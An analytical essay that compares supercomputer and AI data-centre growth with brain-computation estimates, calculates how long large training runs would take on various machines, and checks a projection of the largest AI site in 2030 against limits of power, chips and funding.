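Two other zettaflop forecasts aim for around 2035, so only their efficiency assumptions can be checked so far. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology forecast in 2018 that a zettaflop machine would run on 100 megawatts, which requires 10,000 gigaflops per watt. LineShine achieves 52. Efficiency has improved by 26% a year since Titan and would have to improve by 79% a year to meet the forecast. In a 2023 talk, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, assumed that a zettaflop machine would use about 500 megawatts and that efficiency would double every 2.2 years. At that rate, efficiency would have risen from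 Frontier's 52 gigaflops per watt in 2022 to about 184 by June 2026, but the most efficient machine on that month's list reached 73.

Strohmaier's 2024 warning not to expect ten exaflops by 2030 looks more accurate, because if performance doubled every two years from LineShine's score, it would reach ten exaflops in early 2031.

A forecast also has to specify the numerical precision. The 8-bit ratings of the chips at Colossus 2 already add up to 2.9 zettaflops, so a company could now announce a "zettascale" machine that falls far short of a zettaflop on LINPACK.

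### Comparing machines with the brain

Some forecasters have used supercomputer speeds to estimate when machines could match human intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because engineers could already program some of what it does. In a 1998 paper, he estimated that matching its detection of edges and movement would take about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching all of it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

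The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per connection per second, and got 2 × 10^16 operations per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered both approaches in 1998 and gave a range from 10^14 to 10^17.

The most careful estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. One of its methods assumes that 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses every second and that a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 flop/s. Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. Physics gives some support to the 10^21 figure, because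 a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits of information per second.

| Estimate of the brain's speed | Flop/s | First LINPACK leader above it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998), Bostrom's low figure | 10^14 | BlueGene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10^16 | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| Bostrom's high figure | 10^17 | Summit, 2018 |
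| Carlsmith's unlikely upper figure | 10^21 | None |

The hardware forecasts were quite accurate. Bostrom expected computers to reach the low figure between 2004 and 2008 and the high one between 2015 and 2024, and they reached both within those ranges. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match his figure by about 2010, and his forecast was around three years early. These forecasts mostly covered years when the old growth rate still held, which probably explains why they were more accurate than the later zettaflop forecasts.

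Predicting when a machine would reach a given speed was much easier than predicting what it could do. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, Roadrunner had about the raw speed of a human brain in 2008. It simulated nuclear weapons, but nobody had software that could make it hold a conversation, so speed on that scale was not sufficient for human-level intelligence. This is consistent with Carlsmith, who assumed the right software and warned that it might be very hard to create.

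That speed is also not always necessary. A language model that uses 500 billion weights for every word fragment, at two operations per weight, needs only about 10^14 flop/s, a tenth of Carlsmith's central figure, to write 100 fragments per second, which is faster than any person can write.

Uncertainty about how much computation a brain needs also makes converting a data centre into a number of brains almost meaningless. At its 8-bit rating, Colossus 2 would equal 290 million brains if a brain needs 10^13 flop/s, 2.9 million at 10^15, and three at 10^21.

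### The reply about training

Defenders of these comparisons answer that the speed needed to run a mind is the wrong measure for 2008, because a brain spends years learning and a computer has to do the equivalent work before it can run anything useful. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs 10^24 operations in a billion seconds (about 32 years). Roadrunner would have needed about 31 years to perform that many.

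This reply is convincing about the past, because the method that worked depended on hardware growth. The largest known training run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, according to Our World in Data, a research publication. Roadrunner would have needed around 29,000 years to complete it. Even if someone in 2008 had known how to build today's language models, no machine could have trained one.

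It is much less useful for predicting dates. Google's PaLM model had used about 2.5 × 10^24 operations by 2022, more than the lifetime figure, and GPT-6 Astra used 940 times that figure. A forecaster can still argue that a computer learns less efficiently than a child, or that evolution did much of the brain's learning in advance. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy considered both possibilities, and its estimates ran from around the lifetime figure up to about 10^41 operations for repeating evolution. The range is so wide that the date depends mostly on which comparison the forecaster prefers. Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2040 in two years. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a machine would use its operations so differently from a brain that the brain's total is almost no help in estimating the machine's.

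### How long would the largest training run take?

Training runs offer a more direct way to compare supercomputers with AI sites. The time a run takes is

days = operations ÷ (speed in flop/s × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For an AI site, the speed is the rated speed of the chips multiplied by the share of it that training achieves, called utilisation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes 40%. For the supercomputers, the table uses their measured HPL-MxP scores.

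| Machine | Speed (exaflops) | 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^26 | 9.4 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 7.92 | 146 days | 731 days | 1,374 days |
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 69 days | 347 days | 651 days |
| 1 million H100s, 16-bit | 396 | 2.9 days | 15 days | 27 days |
| 1 million H100s, 8-bit | 792 | 1.5 days | 7.3 days | 14 days |
| Colossus 2, 8-bit | 1,168 | 1.0 days | 5.0 days | 9.3 days |

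The middle run size is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI previously listed as the largest known training run. El Capitan would have needed almost a year to complete it, while a site with a million H100 equivalents would have needed about a week using 8-bit arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra's run would take El Capitan nearly 22 months.

Comparing a measured score with a discounted rating makes little difference here, because 40% of El Capitan's rated 16-bit speed of about 44 exaflops is 17.4 exaflops, very close to its HPL-MxP score. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve El Capitan's time, as it does for the H100s.

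The size of the run is much less certain than the speed of the machine. Developers rarely publish the size, so Epoch AI estimates it from hardware, spending or even a model's test results. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives 90% error ranges from a factor of 3 for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative estimates. With an error of up to a factor of 3 in either direction, GPT-6 Astra's time on El Capitan would be between seven months and more than five years. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so a larger run may already have taken place.

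Training runs may also be smaller than people assume. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, counting the later stages of training. Another forum user replied that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. If the disclosure covers models near the frontier, El Capitan has enough raw speed to train one in about ten weeks. A national laboratory would still need the data, software and staff, and it would have to stop its weapons simulations during the run.

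### Bigger sites don't always mean bigger runs

GPT-6 Astra's training would need about 153,000 H100e over 90 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or twice as many in 16-bit, which is between a tenth and a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. A developer using the whole site for 90 days could perform about 9 × 10^27 operations, nearly ten times as many as the largest known run.

Companies evidently have other uses for the capacity, such as experiments and serving customers. Training computation doesn't rise with every new model either. GPT-5 used less than the earlier GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI attributes this partly to OpenAI's decision to put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, because it gave better returns.

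The computation used in the largest known training run has recently grown slowly. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that trend from Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives about 3.3 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The largest known run by then had used less than a third as much. Growth may really have slowed, or the largest runs may be among those without an estimate, and public data are not enough to tell which.

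Longer training runs have also supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If their length kept increasing by 40% a year, the largest runs in 2030 would last about 16 months. By the end of such a run, the developer's chips and training methods would be out of date.

Forecasters who care about AI's abilities may do better to track them more directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI had published its own record the month before. Pretraining loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, but it leaves out the effects of the reinforcement learning that teaches a model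 to solve problems and write code.

### Is the 2030 projection on track?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects its growth rates forward from the first Colossus to June 2030. By then, the leading site would have 2 million chips with the combined 16-bit speed of 20 million H100s, draw 9 gigawatts and contain $200 billion of hardware. The projection includes intermediate steps, so forecasters can check the early ones.

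| Date | Projected capacity (H100s) | Projected power | Actual or planned sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 | 0.6 GW | Prometheus had 760,000 H100e in May 2026 |
| June 2027 | 1 million | 1 GW | Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e in November 2026 |
| June 2028 | 3 million | 2 GW | Meta's Hyperion plans 3.7 million H100e for January 2028 |
| June 2029 | 8 million | 5 GW | – |
| June 2030 | 20 million | 9 GW | – |

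Capacity has so far grown faster than projected. Colossus 2 passed the level projected for June 2027 at least seven months early. The projection uses 16-bit speed and Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed, but the two totals differ by about 10% for Nvidia's recent chips.

The projection includes power for cooling and other overheads, which IT power leaves out. To estimate total power for hyperscalers, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2. The largest planned site it tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. That is about 2.7 gigawatts in total, which is also ahead of the projection.

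After that the projection gets harder to meet. The increase from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts to Fairwater's 2,263 in about 18 months is growth by a factor of 1.5 a year, well below the recent 2.3. To reach 9 gigawatts by mid-2030, the record would then have to grow by a factor of 1.8 a year for two more years. Known plans don't rule this out, because builders can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, so a site that opens in 2030 may not be in any dataset yet.

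### Plans slip

Epoch AI's June 2026 table also included much shorter-term forecasts, with three sites projected to reach about a million H100e between the start of October and mid-November. Abilene did, but Prometheus had only 770,000 in late November, and the site that QTS is developing in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, wasn't among the five largest. Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has started, so forecasts can miss by months even when a site is already being built.

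Forecasters should discount announcements much more heavily. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that only half of those built will reach their planned power. On that basis, operators would use about a quarter of the total planned power.

The record for the largest site is less sensitive to failures than the total, because only one project has to succeed. Five sites on Epoch AI's list are planned to have more than 1,500 megawatts of IT power. If each had an independent 50% chance of reaching its full size on time, the chance that at least one did would be 97%. In practice, a shortage of turbines or transformers, or a fall in AI investment, could delay all five at once.

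### Power, chips and money

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* predicts that power will be the main constraint. A nine-gigawatt site would use the output of about nine nuclear reactors, enough for roughly nine million American homes by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. No existing industrial site uses that much, and a developer would need permits, equipment and the consent of the people living nearby. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast is for a total of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, spread across several sites.

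The projected computing capacity may not need 9 gigawatts. Hyperion's planned 3.7 million H100e and 1,632 megawatts of IT power equal about 1,900 H100e per megawatt of total power. If efficiency then improves by 34% to 43% a year, as it has recently, 20 million H100e would need only about 4.5 to 5 gigawatts by mid-2030. This estimate depends on which chips Meta installs, and that could easily change.

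Chip supply looks like the least restrictive of the three limits on a single site. The paper estimates that factories will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips in 2030, so one site with 2 million would take between 1% and 27% of the year's output. The low estimate now looks too pessimistic. Buyers added about 13.5 million H100e in 2025, equivalent to 5.3 million B200s, so production was probably already close to 7.4 million chips.

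The projected hardware cost still seems about right. Nine gigawatts of total power is about 7.5 gigawatts of IT power, which would cost $195 billion at Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt. The paper's $90 billion for buildings brings the total to nearly $290 billion. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, so the site would cost a little under a third of one year's spending. A large company or a group of investors could spread that over two or three years.

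The danger is a loss of funding. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend increasingly on lenders and outside investors, who expect AI revenue to keep rising quickly. A power shortage would delay particular sites or push companies to split their capacity between several, but if lenders and investors lost confidence, most of the projects could halt in the same year.

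A single site with the capacity of 20 million H100s by about 2030 is therefore plausible, but one that draws 9 gigawatts is considerably less likely. The same capacity could also be spread across several linked sites. The projection would then overstate the capacity of the largest facility but still be roughly right about the computing available to one developer.
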